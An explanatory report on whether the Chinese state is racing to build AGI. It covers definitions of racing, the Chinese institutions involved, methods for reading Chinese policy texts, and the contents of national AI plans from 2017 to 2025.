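# Is China Racing to Build Advanced AI? The Evidence from Policy Documents and Public Statements

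## What would it mean for China to be in an AI race?

China and the United States are the two leading countries in developing artificial intelligence (AI). The Chinese government made AI a national priority in 2017, when it published a plan to become a global leader in the field by 2030. At that time, Chinese leaders mostly had specific uses in mind, such as surveillance cameras, speech recognition and factory automation. In November 2022, the American company OpenAI released ChatGPT, a chatbot that could handle many kinds of written tasks, and Chinese developers found themselves behind. They recovered quickly, and in early 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek released R1, a model that put Chinese systems at the global frontier, according to *China’s AI Policy at the Crossroads* (Singer and Sheehan, 2025).

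Since ChatGPT's release, many American officials, executives and commentators have said that the United States and China are in a race. They usually describe the prize as AI that can do nearly anything a human mind can do, and say that whoever gets it first will gain a lasting advantage over everyone else. This account includes a claim about what China's leaders are trying to achieve. Testing that claim takes care, because "race" has several meanings and "China" covers many people and institutions with different jobs.

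### Basic terms

*China is running multiple AI races*, a 2026 Brookings commentary, defines artificial general intelligence (AGI) as AI that matches or exceeds people across most cognitive tasks. The philosophers Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025) set a higher bar in *Against racing to AGI*, requiring a system to equal the most competent humans in every cognitive field and to pursue complex goals independently over long periods. Superintelligence, which lies further off, means AI far more capable than the best humans in nearly every field. Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026), in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, suggest that it might be as far above us as we are above frogs or fieldmice.

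A frontier model is one of the most capable AI models at a given time. Building one takes a great deal of compute, meaning the chips and data centres that developers use to train and run models. American companies, above all Nvidia, design most of the best chips, which gives the US government some leverage. Since October 2022 it has used export controls to limit sales to China of advanced AI chips and the equipment for making them.

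Diffusion is the spread of existing AI through industry, government and daily life. It is the main focus of AI Plus, a national programme that China's cabinet, the State Council, set out in August 2025. In *Inside China's mind on AI*, the journalist VandeHei (2026) describes Chinese officials as preoccupied with widespread domestic use that they can monitor and steer. A government can push diffusion hard with the models it already has, so enthusiasm for AI, even when backed by heavy spending, is weak evidence of a push towards AGI.

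### What counts as racing

Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum offer the most usable definition. They say an actor races to AGI if its actions on frontier AI are "primarily driven by the goal to speed up one's AI development" and so to reach AGI before others do. Whether a state is racing therefore depends on its motive, which has to involve a rival. A racing state should avoid anything that would slow its own frontier work, whether regulation or voluntary restraint, and should try to slow its competitors down.

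They add that a race needs a finish line. Countries compete over GDP, but none can win that competition permanently. The finish line they propose is a "decisive strategic advantage", philosopher Nick Bostrom's term for a lead so large that its holder could dominate the world. AGI is the usual target because many people expect it to confer such a lead, but any AI that could do so would count. If AI brings large benefits without such dominance, the two philosophers would not call competition over it a race, since the loser could catch up later.

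This is a strict standard. A ministry that subsidises robots to raise factory output is not racing, nor is a company that rushes out a chatbot to win customers from a competitor, even if both speed up AI development. The word "primarily" also matters a lot, because governments usually have several reasons for what they do, and a state that wanted AGI for mixed reasons might move nearly as fast as one that wanted only to win.

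The standard is hard to apply to chip policy. Washington has relaxed its controls to let Nvidia sell its H200 chip to China under certain conditions, and Beijing, according to Brookings, responded by limiting imports to favour Chinese chipmakers. A government that cared only about reaching AGI first would presumably take every good chip it could get, but one preparing for a long contest and afraid that Washington might cut off supply again could choose to protect its own industry. Rendall and colleagues read the repeated loosening of controls as a sign that the US government has not consistently adopted a racing posture either. Holding one country to a looser standard of racing than the other would give a misleading answer.

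Some analysts look at what Chinese leaders believe about AI rather than at their motives. In April 2025, ChinaTalk, a newsletter on Chinese technology and politics, published a staged debate on whether China was racing. One question was whether Chinese decision-makers were "AGI-pilled", meaning that they expect AI to surpass humans in essentially all relevant domains within years rather than decades, and think this justifies large-scale investment. Leaders who do not believe something like this have little reason to hurry. But a leader who expected AGI soon might tighten regulation or seek an agreement with the other side instead of racing.

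### Four claims that often run together

People who say that China is in an AI race may mean any of the following:

1. China wants to lead the world in AI.
2. Chinese companies compete with American ones.
3. Some Chinese companies are trying to build AGI.
4. The Chinese state is racing to AGI.

Hardly anyone disputes that China wants to lead in AI. It announced this ambition in its 2017 plan, and RAND's *Full Stack*, a 2025 study of Chinese industrial policy, describes state support at every level of the industry, from chips to applications. It is less clear what "leading" means. The term could refer to robots, exports, scientific papers or technical standards, and a country could lead in all of these without building AGI.

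Chinese developers are just as clearly competing for users and revenue, as companies do in other industries. Brookings describes them as competing on efficiency, adoption and putting AI into physical products such as cars, phones and robots. They publish most of their leading models for anyone to download, and downloads of Chinese models on Hugging Face, the main site for sharing them, have overtaken those of American models.

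DeepSeek founder Liang Wenfeng and Alibaba chief executive Eddie Wu both name AGI as their goal. Brookings treats them as exceptions in an industry that talks about AGI less than the American industry does. Several other founders mentioned in ChinaTalk's debate share the goal. The debate also covered Robin Li of Baidu, who has said that nobody yet knows how to reach AGI.

Analysts disagree mainly about whether the Chinese state is racing. The Wire China's *China isn’t racing to artificial general intelligence — but U.S. companies are* (2025) calls the AGI race a misleading narrative and argues that Beijing's strategy puts long-term development first. ChinaTalk judged that the sceptic made the stronger case in its debate, especially on government policy, but warned that its evidence reflected only early 2025. Rendall and colleagues, writing in autumn 2026, still conclude that China "does not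 yet appear bent on racing to superintelligence". By contrast, the Jamestown Foundation (2025), a Washington research organisation, places AGI at the centre of Beijing's plans. It sees frontier breakthroughs and diffusion as inseparable parts of a single strategy, with milestones in 2027, 2030 and 2035.

These positions are less opposed than they look. If Jamestown is right that the Party wants AGI as part of national modernisation, then AGI is a state goal. But racing also requires that the wish to reach AGI before the Americans governs Chinese decisions, which Jamestown's claim would not show. A state can pursue AGI as one aim among many and on its own timetable, and some of the sharpest disagreements in this field come from mistaking that for either racing or indifference.

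### Intention and capability

The quality of Chinese models is a separate question from what anyone in China intends. A country can stay close to the leader without racing. Its government might care mostly about factories and hospitals, while its companies read the leader's published research, train their models partly on the outputs of the leader's models (a practice called distillation), and stay a few months behind at a fraction of the cost. Another country's government might declare a crash programme and give it every chip in the country, but have so few chips that the country falls three years behind despite racing.

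China resembles the first country in some respects. Brookings reports that DeepSeek's V3.2 model nearly matched OpenAI's GPT-5 and Google's Gemini 3 on complex reasoning, probably with far less compute. The American company Anthropic has accused three Chinese laboratories of large-scale distillation, though Brookings thinks this explains only part of the result, because Chinese developers have also published real technical innovations. This narrow gap is evidence about engineering, chips and copying, but it provides little evidence of why anyone wanted to close it.

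The opposite mistake, treating Chinese ambitions as achievements, is also common. In *Why the US May Never Feel Comfortable Pacing*, the researcher Qian complains that Americans keep making it, and notes that evaluations over the past year have consistently put Chinese models months behind American ones.

Capability can still change intentions. Singer and Sheehan find that since 2017, Chinese leaders have repeatedly loosened control and encouraged growth when they felt technologically weak, then reasserted control when they felt strong. If Chinese companies caught up, the leadership might form an ambition it did not have before. But based on the pattern so far, it would be at least as likely to tighten the rules.

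### Who acts for China

Sheehan's *Who should the U.S. Talk to in China on AI?* is the best short guide to the Chinese side. He wrote it after Donald Trump and Xi Jinping agreed in May 2026 to begin a dialogue on AI. The table follows his account for the Party and government bodies and adds the other important actors.

| Actor | What it controls |
|---|---|
| Communist Party leadership: Xi, the Politburo and its Standing Committee, and the Party commissions | Political direction and approval of major policy |
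| State Council, under Premier Li Qiang | Major development plans, including the 2017 plan and AI Plus |
| National Development and Reform Commission (NDRC) | Economic planning, the carrying out of AI Plus, and coordination of AI policy among ministries |
| Ministry of Science and Technology | Scientific advice to the leadership and money for large national projects |
| Ministry of Industry and Information Technology | Industrial applications and many technical standards |
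| Cyberspace Administration of China | Binding AI rules, registration of models and testing before release |
| Provinces and cities | Local subsidies, research parks and AI strategies |
| State-backed laboratories, such as the Shanghai AI Laboratory | Basic research, work on standards and training of researchers |
| Private companies, such as DeepSeek and Alibaba | Their own research, models and products |
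| People's Liberation Army, under the Party's Central Military Commission | Military research, purchases and use |

Formal titles can be misleading because, as Sheehan stresses, real power lies with the Party, which directs state bodies through its commissions and through Party committees inside those bodies. The Cyberspace Administration, for instance, is also the office of a Party commission under Cai Qi, Xi's chief of staff. Other arrangements are hard to see. The leadership apparently gave the NDRC its coordinating role after ChatGPT appeared but never announced it, and Sheehan does not know how well the coordination works. He describes parts of his map as informed speculation.

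These bodies have different goals and sometimes work against each other. In April 2023 the Cyberspace Administration published draft rules for generative AI that would have made developers guarantee the truth and accuracy of all their training data and outputs, which no developer could do. Chinese scholars held roundtables and published objections, Baidu and other companies lobbied quietly, and the final version in July was less strict. Provinces also compete with one another to become national AI hubs, so a local plan that promises AGI may be more a bid for talent and investment than a statement of what Beijing wants.

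Even highly authoritative publications need careful interpretation. In November 2026 *Qiushi*, the Party's theoretical journal, warned that an "intelligence explosion" could threaten human survival. The blogger jacquesthibs (2026), in *Trump on superintelligence*, cites this warning alongside the company Zhipu's hope that its next model will be "fully self-training", and adds that some readers may see the article as the journal's own view rather than a change of policy. A quotation from either *Qiushi* or Zhipu would give a poor picture of "what China thinks". The next section discusses how much weight each kind of text deserves.

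None of this makes Chinese companies independent in the way American ones are. *China's Techno-Industrial Strategy in the Xi Era* (DiPippo, Sine and Lenain, 2026) describes a system in which the Party-state sets priorities, steers money towards them and disciplines both companies and local governments. During its crackdown on the technology industry between 2020 and 2022, the state halted the stock-market listing of the payments company Ant Group and fined Alibaba $2.8 billion. If DeepSeek pursues AGI, the state is tolerating the effort rather than directing it, and could withdraw that tolerance.

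### Why the answer matters

The case for the United States racing to build AGI depends partly on whether China is racing. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum, who oppose racing, break that case into four assumptions: that AGI is feasible soon, that it would give whoever controls it a decisive strategic advantage, that national security depends on who controls it, and that some other actor is racing or is likely to. If no rival is racing or soon will be, the United States has no urgent need to race.

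American policy has partly followed this reasoning. In 2024 the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, recommended a programme to acquire AGI, modelled on the Manhattan Project. According to The Wire China, the wish to beat China to AGI also reportedly motivated the Biden administration's chip controls. That wish now shapes the debate about slowing AI development. Qian quotes Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, who called in September 2026 for the industry to pace itself but wrote that any slowdown would be "limited by the lead that US companies have" over authoritarian states.

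Amodei's argument depends less on Chinese motives than it may seem to, because if American companies stopped for long enough, Chinese companies working at an ordinary commercial pace would pass them even if Beijing were not racing. Evidence that China is not racing is therefore not enough to determine how long the United States could pause without being overtaken. It is more useful for predicting how Beijing would respond to American choices, including whether it would use a pause to sprint ahead and whether it might accept limits on itself. The evidence also matters because believing in a race could start one. Rendall and colleagues think that even if China is not racing now, it may feel compelled to start if the American narrative takes hold.

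## How do analysts infer intentions from Chinese texts?

Outsiders don't attend the Politburo's discussions of AI, and Chinese leaders rarely take unscripted questions about it. Foreigners learn most of what they know about the leadership's intentions from the plans, speeches, meeting summaries and articles that Chinese institutions choose to publish. Analysts read these texts for clues, as American government analysts did with Nazi propaganda during the Second World War. Their successors applied the same approach to the Soviet Union and then to China.

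In *Valedictory*, a 2018 essay on method, the former CIA analyst Miller explains that if a regime controls the media and uses them as instruments of policy, editors' choices reflect political choices, so an analyst can work backwards from the text to its purpose. The information may be false, but the analyst knows who released it, which is not the case with Beijing rumours. Miller says analysts used this method to detect the tensions of the early 1950s that later split China from the Soviet Union, and to read the signals that preceded the American opening to China in 1972.

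After 1945, the scholar Alexander George could check wartime analysts' conclusions about German propaganda against Joseph Goebbels's diary and other captured records. Analysts have no comparable records for Xi Jinping's AI policy, so they have to test their readings against other evidence.

### Reading a document step by step

Analysts start by finding the Chinese original, because the translation of a single word can affect whether a text seems to describe a race. In the 2017 national plan, the State Council set the goal of making China a *zhuyao* (主要) world centre for AI innovation by 2030. *Zhuyao* can mean "main" or "major", and Chinese has no equivalent of "a" and "the". A translator can therefore write either "the world's primary AI innovation centre", which implies overtaking the United States, or "a major AI innovation centre", which does not. Similarly, *anquan* (安全) covers both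 safety and security, so a sentence about AI *anquan* may concern runaway systems, hackers or political stability. Analysts also dispute whether *tongyong rengong zhineng* means AGI or merely general-purpose AI.

The original also shows what kind of document it is. For example, the April 2023 text on generative AI was a draft, so quoting it as Chinese law would have been a mistake.

Analysts next establish who issued the text. In the 2012 study *Chinese Leadership and Elite Responses to the U.S. Pacific Pivot*, Swaine quotes Miller's rule that the authority of an official comment depends on its issuer's place in the institutional hierarchy. Formal statements in the name of the Party or government top his list of diplomatic texts, above foreign ministry statements, remarks by the ministry's spokespeople and its daily press briefings. The table applies Miller's rule to the kinds of text that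 come up most often in debates about Chinese AI.

| Text | Who stands behind it | What it can show |
|---|---|---|
| Politburo readout | The top Party leadership | Agreed priorities, in summary form and without the disagreements |
| State Council opinion | China's cabinet | Goals and instructions for ministries and provinces, which usually have to work out the details |
| Ministry notice | One ministry, or several acting together | Narrower tasks, often with deadlines or rules for applicants |
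| *People's Daily* article | The Party's Central Committee if it is an editorial; only the author if it is an ordinary signed piece | The Party line, or one view that editors were willing to print |
| *Qiushi* article | Depends on the author: Xi's own texts rank far above a scholar's | A leader's instructions, or an argument within the Party |
| Scholar's essay | The author | What advisers are urging and what censors allow |
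| Company interview | The founder or the company | The company's aims, and what it wants investors, recruits and officials to hear |

Some of these names are misleading. A State Council "opinion" is a government policy document that officials cannot treat as one view among several. A readout is a summary that officials have prepared for publication, not a transcript. Xinhua, the state news agency, typically issues the readout, and *People's Daily* prints it on the front page the next day, as happened with the propaganda conference described in China Media Project's *Enforcing the CCP's Media Leadership*.

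In *People's Daily*, the rare "editorial department article" outranks an ordinary editorial, which outranks a "commentator article". Articles under pen names that stand for an institution rank below these. The best-known pen name is Zhong Sheng, which sounds like "voice of the centre". Specialists have revised their rankings of such articles. Swaine called Zhong Sheng articles quasi-authoritative in 2012 but later classed them as, at best, a more prominent kind of non-authoritative source, according to The China Project's *Who speaks for the Chinese government?* (2017).

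*Global Times*, a nationalist tabloid that foreign reporters often quote, ranks lower still. *People's Daily* owns it, but it is a commercial paper and does not speak for its owner. In 2016, after President-elect Donald Trump took a call from Taiwan's president, *The Guardian* used a *Global Times* editorial as the basis for a headline about China planning to take Taiwan by force.

Swaine's study of Chinese reactions to the Obama administration's "pivot" to Asia shows how much a source's rank can change an analyst's conclusion. He found only a handful of authoritative or quasi-authoritative texts that explicitly addressed the policy from October 2011, when American officials began announcing it clearly. The authoritative ones were muted and sometimes conciliatory, and nearly all came from press conferences. He also found about a hundred non-authoritative pieces, which were generally harsher.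 An analyst who collected quotations without considering rank would have reported that China was angry, when the government had chosen to say little.

The political scientist Jessica Chen Weiss told The China Project that even low-ranking texts can reveal domestic pressure on the government, though the government is allowing that pressure to exist. She said they also show the limits of acceptable debate from day to day.

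Analysts then compare the wording with earlier texts. Party writers repeat fixed formulas, so a small change can be significant. Miller's example is the "four modernizations" of agriculture, industry, science and technology, and national defence, which Premier Zhou Enlai announced as goals in 1964. For years Chinese media always listed them in the same order. In February 1981 they began putting industry ahead of agriculture. They kept to the new order consistently, which showed that the change was deliberate, but no authoritative explanation ever appeared.

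The same technique works for AI. An analyst can record when a phrase first appears in a high-level text, which phrase it replaces, and whether later texts repeat, qualify or drop it. But as Miller's example shows, a new formula is good evidence that somebody made a decision and much weaker evidence of why. Whether China is racing depends on its motives, so tracking formulas can hardly establish that on its own.

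After a major text comes out, analysts look at how the rest of the party and government respond. Party newspapers explain it, ministries turn it into tasks, and provinces write their own versions. The industry ministry followed the 2017 plan with a three-year action plan that set goals for particular sectors. That action plan expired in 2020 without a successor, and the government covered AI in its broader Five-Year Plan instead, a change that analysts would have missed if they had relied only on the 2017 plan.

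Analysts can ask how much freedom a directive leaves to the officials who receive it. In *Ambiguity and Clarity in China's Adaptive Policy Communication*, Ang (2023) sorts directives from the Central Committee and the State Council into three colours. Black directives clearly state what officials can do, red ones clearly state what they cannot do, and grey ones are ambiguous. The share of grey directives peaked in 2015, during Xi's rule, according to Oxfam's *How Beijing Commands*, a summary of Ang's results. A vague reference to AGI could therefore be an invitation to experiment, and analysts should not assume that it shows indifference.

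The last step is to check budgets and conduct, because a plan may not show what a government will do. The national target was a core AI industry worth 150 billion yuan by 2020, and the provinces' targets added up to more than twice that. One estimate put the industry's actual size in 2019 at 57 billion yuan. Heilongjiang, a poorer province in the north-east, aimed for a 5 billion yuan industry by 2020. In 2019 the provincial branch of the Jiusan Society, one of China's minor parties, was still complaining of weak research capacity, missing infrastructure and too little investment. Although Heilongjiang's plan was good evidence of what provincial leaders thought Beijing wanted to hear, it was a poor guide to what the province was about to build.

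### Common errors

Even with an accurate translation, selective quotation can support almost any conclusion. The 2017 plan names hundreds of applications of AI, so a writer who wants to show that Beijing cares most about weapons, hospitals or surveillance can find a suitable line. Analysts can guard against this by reading the whole document and checking how much of it deals with the subject, where the passage sits and what the surrounding sentences add. The choice of documents also matters, because a striking speech is more likely to be translated into English than a dull notice about grants for factory software, even if the notice affects more people.

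A related mistake is to treat slogans as orders. An order names someone who must carry it out, and usually a task and a date, whereas a call for China to "seize the commanding heights" of technology doesn't tell officials what specifically to do. Slogans still have effects, because ambitious local officials compete to act on them. Analysts should look for the orders and money that follow a slogan before deciding what it meant.

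Analysts can also easily mistake lobbying for policy. Chinese scholars and think-tank researchers advance their careers by pitching ideas to the leadership, as Miller points out, much as their counterparts in Washington do. Two groups of scholars have written full drafts of a national AI law. These are unofficial proposals, though they look official to a foreign reader, and China's legislature did not include an AI law in its plan for 2025. Companies lobby too. A founder who warns that China will fall behind unless it builds AGI may be sincere, but he may also want subsidies or better access to chips. His warning becomes evidence about the state only when officials adopt it, and formula tracking is a good way to check whether they have.

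Analysts also consider who a text is written for. Chinese diplomats and state media produce a lot of material for foreigners, and they have good reason to present China as peaceful, cooperative or unstoppable. Analysts can compare the English version of a text with the Chinese one to see what the editors added or left out. Texts for officials at home deserve more weight, because those officials may carry out a misleading instruction, which gives leaders a reason not to issue one. What Beijing tells foreigners still matters, because other governments can hold it to a public promise to cooperate on AI safety, whether or not the promise was sincere.

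Analysts can also err in the opposite direction. After learning to distrust slogans, scholars and diplomats, they may dismiss all evidence that China wants AGI while accepting every statement about practical applications. The November 2026 *Qiushi* article on an "intelligence explosion" needs the same questions about authorship and follow-up whether a reader hopes to find it alarming or reassuring.

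### Counting instead of quoting

Researchers can reduce selective quotation by analysing large collections of text statistically. Hine and Floridi compared four national documents with 28 plans from provinces, autonomous regions and cities. They counted words and used a standard measure that gives more weight to words that are frequent in one document but rare in the others. They found that both national and local plans prioritised applications over basic research. They also searched for similar passages and found that many local plans contained boilerplate, especially about guiding ideology. This left them unsure how far the plans were real development efforts rather than lip service.

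This is some evidence against an early race to AGI, since a state rushing to build it would presumably have written more about research. But word counts measure emphasis, and a short paragraph on basic research could come with more money than several pages on smart farming. The plans also predate ChatGPT, so they cannot show whether its release changed anyone's mind.

In *Dual-Axis Policy Entailment*, Chang, Ang and Sun (2026) tried to measure how Chinese policy changes over time by comparing pairs of earlier and later paragraphs from policy documents. Experts labelled 1,000 pairs according to whether both paragraphs govern the same programme or initiative and, if so, whether the later one continues, expands, restricts or reverses the earlier policy. They labelled pairs that don't govern the same programme or initiative as irrelevant. The researchers used these labels to train Qwen3-14B,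 an open-weight model from Alibaba, and then ran it on AI-related documents from national bodies, ministries and provinces.

| Period | Pairs | Expansions | Restrictions | Reversals | Irrelevant |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hu Jintao, 2003–2012 | 716 | 36 | 10 | 0 | 76% |
| Xi Jinping, 2013–2024 | 65,311 | 1,147 | 86 | 18 | 93% |

In Chang and colleagues' count of changes to Chinese AI policy, expansions outnumbered restrictions by nearly four to one under Hu and by about thirteen to one under Xi. The researchers count a change as an expansion if it broadens coverage or resources, but also if it adds obligations or makes rules more stringent, so these ratios don't show that the government is speeding up AI development. Under this definition, requiring chatbot developers to pass more safety tests would be an expansion, and excusing them from the tests would be a restriction. The researchers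 say their results contradict the common Western picture of steadily tightening AI policy, but the counts give that claim little support, since much of any tightening would be counted as expansion. The counts do show that the Chinese state has been increasingly active on AI.

The raw numbers also depend on how many documents exist. The Xi period has about 90 times as many pairs as the Hu period, but the share that the model classed as expansions fell from 5.0% under Hu to 1.8% under Xi. Jilin supplied more than a quarter of the provincial pairs. The comparison between levels of government is more informative. The model found an expansion, restriction or reversal in 9.7% of the pairs whose later document was national, but only 1.6% of those whose later document was provincial. This fits what Hine and Floridi found about boilerplate and supports the usual practice of reading central documents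 first.

The researchers compared the model's labels with those of human experts using Cohen's kappa, on which 0 means no more agreement than chance would produce and 1 means perfect agreement. Two experts who labelled the same sample scored 0.527 with each other. The trained model scored 0.524 against the expert labels, while the best model without this training scored only about 0.34. So the trained model did about as well as a second expert, but the experts disagreed a good deal. In the 20 cases where both experts thought the later paragraph continued, expanded or restricted the earlier policy, they chose the same one of those three labels only seven times. Reversals were easier to label because Chinese officials often use standard words of repeal and cite the old document's number.

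The researchers also read ten of the model's most confident findings by hand and judged eight of them clearly correct. This sample is very small, and it came from a newer collection of government documents on all subjects, so it does not directly test the AI results. The AI data stop in 2024, before DeepSeek's R1 and the AI Plus programme. The collection also contains no classified documents or unpublished Party papers, where one would expect to find evidence of a secret AGI project.

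### How much does missing evidence count?

Secrecy affects policy debates as well as projects. Miller describes a system of "internal" publications in which Chinese officials and experts can argue more freely while the leadership is still deciding. The public media then explain and defend the decision. Public agreement that China should focus on applications would therefore reveal little about how close the argument had been, or whether a strong minority had wanted a crash programme for AGI. There is also a separate system for confidential documents.

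Bayes' rule, the standard formula for updating a probability on new evidence, helps to show how much depends on secrecy. The numbers in this example are illustrative, since nobody has measured them. Suppose an analyst starts with a 30% probability that the Chinese leadership is racing to AGI. A national plan then appears that mentions AGI. The analyst thinks there was a 90% chance of such a mention if the leadership is racing and a 50% chance if it is not, because a government might include AGI in a long list of technologies without being in any hurry. The new probability is

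(0.3 × 0.9) ÷ (0.3 × 0.9 + 0.7 × 0.5) = 0.27 ÷ 0.62, or about 44%.

The analyst next looks for a central AGI project and finds none. Suppose the chance of finding none is 30% if the leadership is racing and 90% if it is not. The probability that the leadership is racing then falls to about 20%. But a secret project might usually stay hidden. If the chance of finding none is 70% even when the leadership is racing, the probability falls only to 37.5%.

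| Evidence | Chance of seeing it if racing | Chance of seeing it if not racing | Probability of racing afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | – | – | 30% |
| A plan mentions AGI | 0.9 | 0.5 | 44% |
| Then: no central project is visible | 0.3 | 0.9 | 20% |
| Or: the same, if secret projects usually stay hidden | 0.7 | 0.9 | 37.5% |

Two analysts could read the same documents and reach estimates of 20% and 37.5% because they disagree about how well China can hide a large project. More quotations would not settle that disagreement. It would be more useful to ask how many chips, how much electricity and how many well-known researchers such a project would need, and who would notice if they were missing from elsewhere.

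Translation also affects the estimate. If the Chinese phrase in the plan may mean only general-purpose AI, a government that is not racing is much more likely to use it. If the analyst raises that likelihood from 50% to 80%, the plan increases their estimate of the probability that China is racing from 30% to only 33%.

The calculation also assumes that each piece of evidence adds new information, which is often untrue in China because many outlets repeat one source. The China Project reported a leaked censorship instruction, which is hard to authenticate, telling Chinese media shortly before Trump's first inauguration to use only Xinhua's copy for news about relations with the United States. Ten newspapers that follow such an order provide one piece of evidence about the leadership's views. If the analyst counted the AGI plan and two articles restating it as three independent signs of racing,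 the probability would wrongly climb from 30% to 71%.

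## What do China's national plans want AI to do?

Most arguments about what Beijing wants from AI rest on five central texts. Two are State Council policy documents, one is a Party resolution on reform, and two are readouts of Politburo study sessions, at which an outside expert briefs China's top leaders and Xi then gives instructions. The texts date from 2017 to 2025. AI went from recognising faces to writing software in that period, but the aims in the texts changed much less.

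### The 2017 plan

The State Council's *New Generation Artificial Intelligence Development Plan* (July 2017) begins with foreign competition. It says that the major developed countries are treating AI as a strategy for competitiveness and security, and that China must build its own "first-mover advantage". It then turns to problems at home, saying that AI will provide a new engine for an economy in need of restructuring, improve medical care, pensions and other services as the population ages, and help the authorities keep society stable by noticing shifts in "group cognition" early.

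The plan has goals for three dates:

| Year | Where Chinese AI should stand | Core AI industry | Related industries |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2020 | In step with the most advanced countries | Over 150 billion yuan | Over 1 trillion yuan |
| 2025 | Major breakthroughs in basic theory; some technologies and applications world-leading | Over 400 billion yuan | Over 5 trillion yuan |
| 2030 | World-leading in theory, technology and applications; a main world centre for AI innovation | Over 1 trillion yuan | Over 10 trillion yuan |

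By official figures, China has easily beaten its targets for the size of its AI industry. In March 2026 the industry minister, Li Lecheng, valued the core AI industry in 2025 at more than 1.2 trillion yuan (about $174 billion), according to Xinhua's *China's core AI industry scale tops 1.2 trln yuan in 2025* (2026). That is three times the target for 2025 and already above the one for 2030. But it is unclear whether officials still count the same things. In August a research institute under Li's ministry gave the same figure for the AI industry as a whole, according to Xinhua's *China's AI industry tops 1.2 trln yuan in 2025, up 40 pct* (2026). The 2017 drafters, however, expected related industries to be about ten times the size of the core. And if the industry was worth only 57 billion yuan in 2019, it would have had to grow by about 66% a year to reach 1.2 trillion in 2025, whereas the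 institute put growth in 2025 at 40%. Revenue is also weak evidence of whether Chinese AI leads the world.

The drafters acknowledged that China lacked major original results in basic theory and core algorithms, lagged in high-end chips, and had far too few top researchers. Their first principle was "Technology-Led" development, with long-term support for frontier research. Another was "Market-Dominant" development, which meant that companies would choose the technical routes while the government planned, supported and regulated. Five months later the industry ministry issued its three-year action plan, which included what DigiChina's *Chinese Government Outlines AI Ambitions Through 2020* calls "concrete metrics". DigiChina is a Stanford project that translates and analyses Chinese technology policy.

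The phrase "first-mover advantage" is about as close as these texts come to the language of a race. But the goals attached to it concern the size of an industry and China's standing in a field, and neither goal has the finish line that a race in the strict sense requires.

### The 2018 study session and the 2024 resolution

On 31 October 2018, the Politburo held a study session on AI, with a lecture by Gao Wen, a Peking University professor who sat on the committee advising the government on the 2017 plan. The readout, translated in DigiChina's *Xi Jinping Calls for 'Healthy Development' of AI* (2018), has no figures or deadlines. DigiChina cites the scholar Yiyi Lu, who has written that study sessions help build consensus among leaders and send signals to lower officials. Since the plan was already in place, this session was most likely meant to put Xi's personal authority behind it.

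Xi called AI an important means of gaining the initiative in global scientific and technological competition. He urged scientists to enter the "no man's land" at the frontier and said China must hold the critical technologies in its own hands. But he spent at least as long on the economy. He said China was moving from fast growth to what the Party calls high-quality growth, and needed AI to raise productivity in farming, manufacturing and services. He also asked for AI in elder care, education, transport and public security. The Politburo didn't hold another study session on AI for six and a half years.

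In July 2024, twenty months after ChatGPT's release, the CPC Central Committee adopted *Further Deepening Reform Comprehensively to Advance Chinese Modernization* (2024), a resolution of sixty numbered points with a deadline of 2029. The resolution has no separate point on AI, but lists it among eight strategic industries, alongside aerospace, biomedicine and quantum technology. It discusses generative AI as part of managing the internet, and AI safety in the same point as food, drugs and workplace accidents. Chips and basic software appear in a passage on secure supply chains, next to machine tools and medical equipment.

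If China's leaders had expected AGI to decide the balance of world power, they would probably have given it more space in the resolution. This is weak evidence, however, because the resolution covered institutions of every kind, from pensions to the courts, and gave few subjects much space. It also instructed the state to let capable private companies lead national projects on major technologies and to give them more access to its research facilities, which could matter a good deal for frontier AI.

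China Media Project (2024) noted that commentators found few specifics in the resolution as a whole. The resolution's promise of an oversight system for AI safety reappeared in more detail the following spring.

### The April 2025 study session

The second AI study session took place on 25 April 2025, three months after DeepSeek released R1. ChinaTalk (2025) described DeepSeek as the obvious reason for the session, because one planned in January would have been ready by April. It also noted that the session came about as long after ChatGPT's launch as the 2018 session did after the program AlphaGo beat the Go champion Lee Sedol. If this is more than coincidence, it suggests that China's leaders take up AI a couple of years after a shock from abroad.

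According to Xinhua's *At the 20th Collective Study Session of the CCP Central Committee Politburo* (2025), Xi called for self-reliance and a strong orientation towards applications. He said China needed breakthroughs in basic theory, methods and tools to "win superiority" in AI. He told officials to concentrate on high-end chips and foundational software, and to build a system of hardware and software free of foreign control. He also spoke of "unprecedented risks and challenges" and asked for technology monitoring, early warning and emergency response.

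Specialists disagreed about this short text in DigiChina's *Xi's Message to the Politburo on AI*. Kristy Loke, an independent researcher, took its emphasis on applications to mean that China thinks it can win its competition with the United States through adoption, without pursuing AGI. Paul Triolo of the Asia Society read it as a direct response to American chip controls and summed up the leadership's attitude as "game on for AI supremacy". Helen Toner of Georgetown University was struck by how little had changed. The readout did not mention large language models, agents or AGI, and the invited lecturer, Zheng Nanning, was a computer-vision researcher from an older school.

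Toner's observation is the easiest to check, and it is correct. Loke and Triolo both go beyond the text, though the passage on chips gives Triolo a firm basis for his reading. Their readings can both be right, because a government can feel threatened by American controls and urgently want its own chips while intending to use them mainly in factories and hospitals.

### AI Plus

The State Council's *Deepening the Implementation of the "Artificial Intelligence+" Initiative* (2025) came four months later and is the most detailed of the five texts. It is addressed to every province and ministry and names six fields for AI: science, industry, consumption, people's livelihoods, governance and global cooperation. Its instructions include AI-assisted plant breeding, virtual teachers, companionship for the elderly and the supervision of public tenders. Eight further items cover what this requires,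 including better models, data, compute, open-source software and trained people.

The targets are the best-known part of the document, and people often misquote them. The State Council wants the penetration rate of "new generation smart terminal devices" and AI agents to exceed 70% by 2027 and 90% by 2030. These devices include AI phones and computers, connected cars, robots and wearables. Agents are programs that carry out tasks for a user. VandeHei describes the second target as integrating AI across 90% of the economy, which is a far larger claim, because a country where 90% of phones run an AI assistant might still have factories that barely use AI. The English summary on the Chinese government's website, China Daily's *China issues guideline to accelerate 'AI Plus' integration across key sectors* (2025), also uses the narrower wording.

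In *China's next five-year bet on AI*, Rebecca Arcesati of MERICS, a German institute that studies China, calls these numbers aspirational and doesn't think officials can use them to manage their work. She says the detailed roadmaps are in sectoral and provincial plans, and cites observers who see the percentages as signals to Party officials and companies about where the central leadership wants them to focus. The United States Studies Centre, an Australian research institute, adds that Beijing has given no guidance on how to measure penetration and has left regions to adapt the programme to their own conditions.

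The State Council didn't say whether its 70% penetration target refers to devices sold in a year, devices in use, or the people and firms that use them. If it meant annual sales, manufacturers could reach 70% by putting an assistant on every new phone, without much effect on productivity. The document sets no penalty for provinces that fall short. It gives the National Development and Reform Commission the job of coordinating, but no power to punish anyone.

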